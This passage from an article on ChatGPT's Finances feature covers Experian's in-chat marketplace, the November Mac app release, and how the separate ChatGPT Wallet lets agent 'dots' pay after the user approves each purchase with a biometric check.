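Some financial companies are trying to reach customers through ChatGPT instead of competing with it. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Now Helps You Pick a Credit Card* (2026) reported in August that Experian was building a financial marketplace inside ChatGPT, adding one type of product at a time. OpenAI may also allow budgeting apps to advertise, so a free user who asks Finances for help with a budget could see an ad for a competing app.

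### The Mac app

In November, OpenAI added Finances to ChatGPT's desktop app for Mac. IT之家 reported the release on November 12, Chinese time (November 11 in the United States). Mac users previously had to open Finances in a browser. After updating the app, they could find it in the sidebar.

The Mac version uses the same Plaid connections and is also read-only. The report doesn't mention the Windows app.

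### ChatGPT Wallet can pay, but Finances still can't

On November 13, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets ChatGPT pay for things with a user's card. Wallet has a different purpose from Finances, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve bank cards.

Wallet works through a "dot", an agent in ChatGPT that can keep working on a task between conversations. A user might ask their dot to find a sweater. Before the dot pays, the user reviews the shop, item, total and card, then approves the purchase with Face ID, Touch ID or another biometric check. According to Releasebot, Wallet gives the shop a substitute for the card number, which keeps the real one hidden from both the dot and the shop.

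Wallet was at first available only to US Pro subscribers aged 18 or older who had an eligible US card and billing address. OpenAI extended it to Plus 19 days later, on December 2, when it also brought dots to that plan. Finances took more than twice as long to move from Pro to Plus. Free and Go users do not have Wallet.

Before ChatGPT can spend money with a card connected to Finances, the user has to add the card to Wallet separately and approve each purchase. If the same card is connected to both, purchases made through Wallet should later appear among the transactions in Finances.

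OpenAI still says in its help article on Finances that "ChatGPT cannot" move money. That remains true of Finances, but no longer of ChatGPT as a whole.
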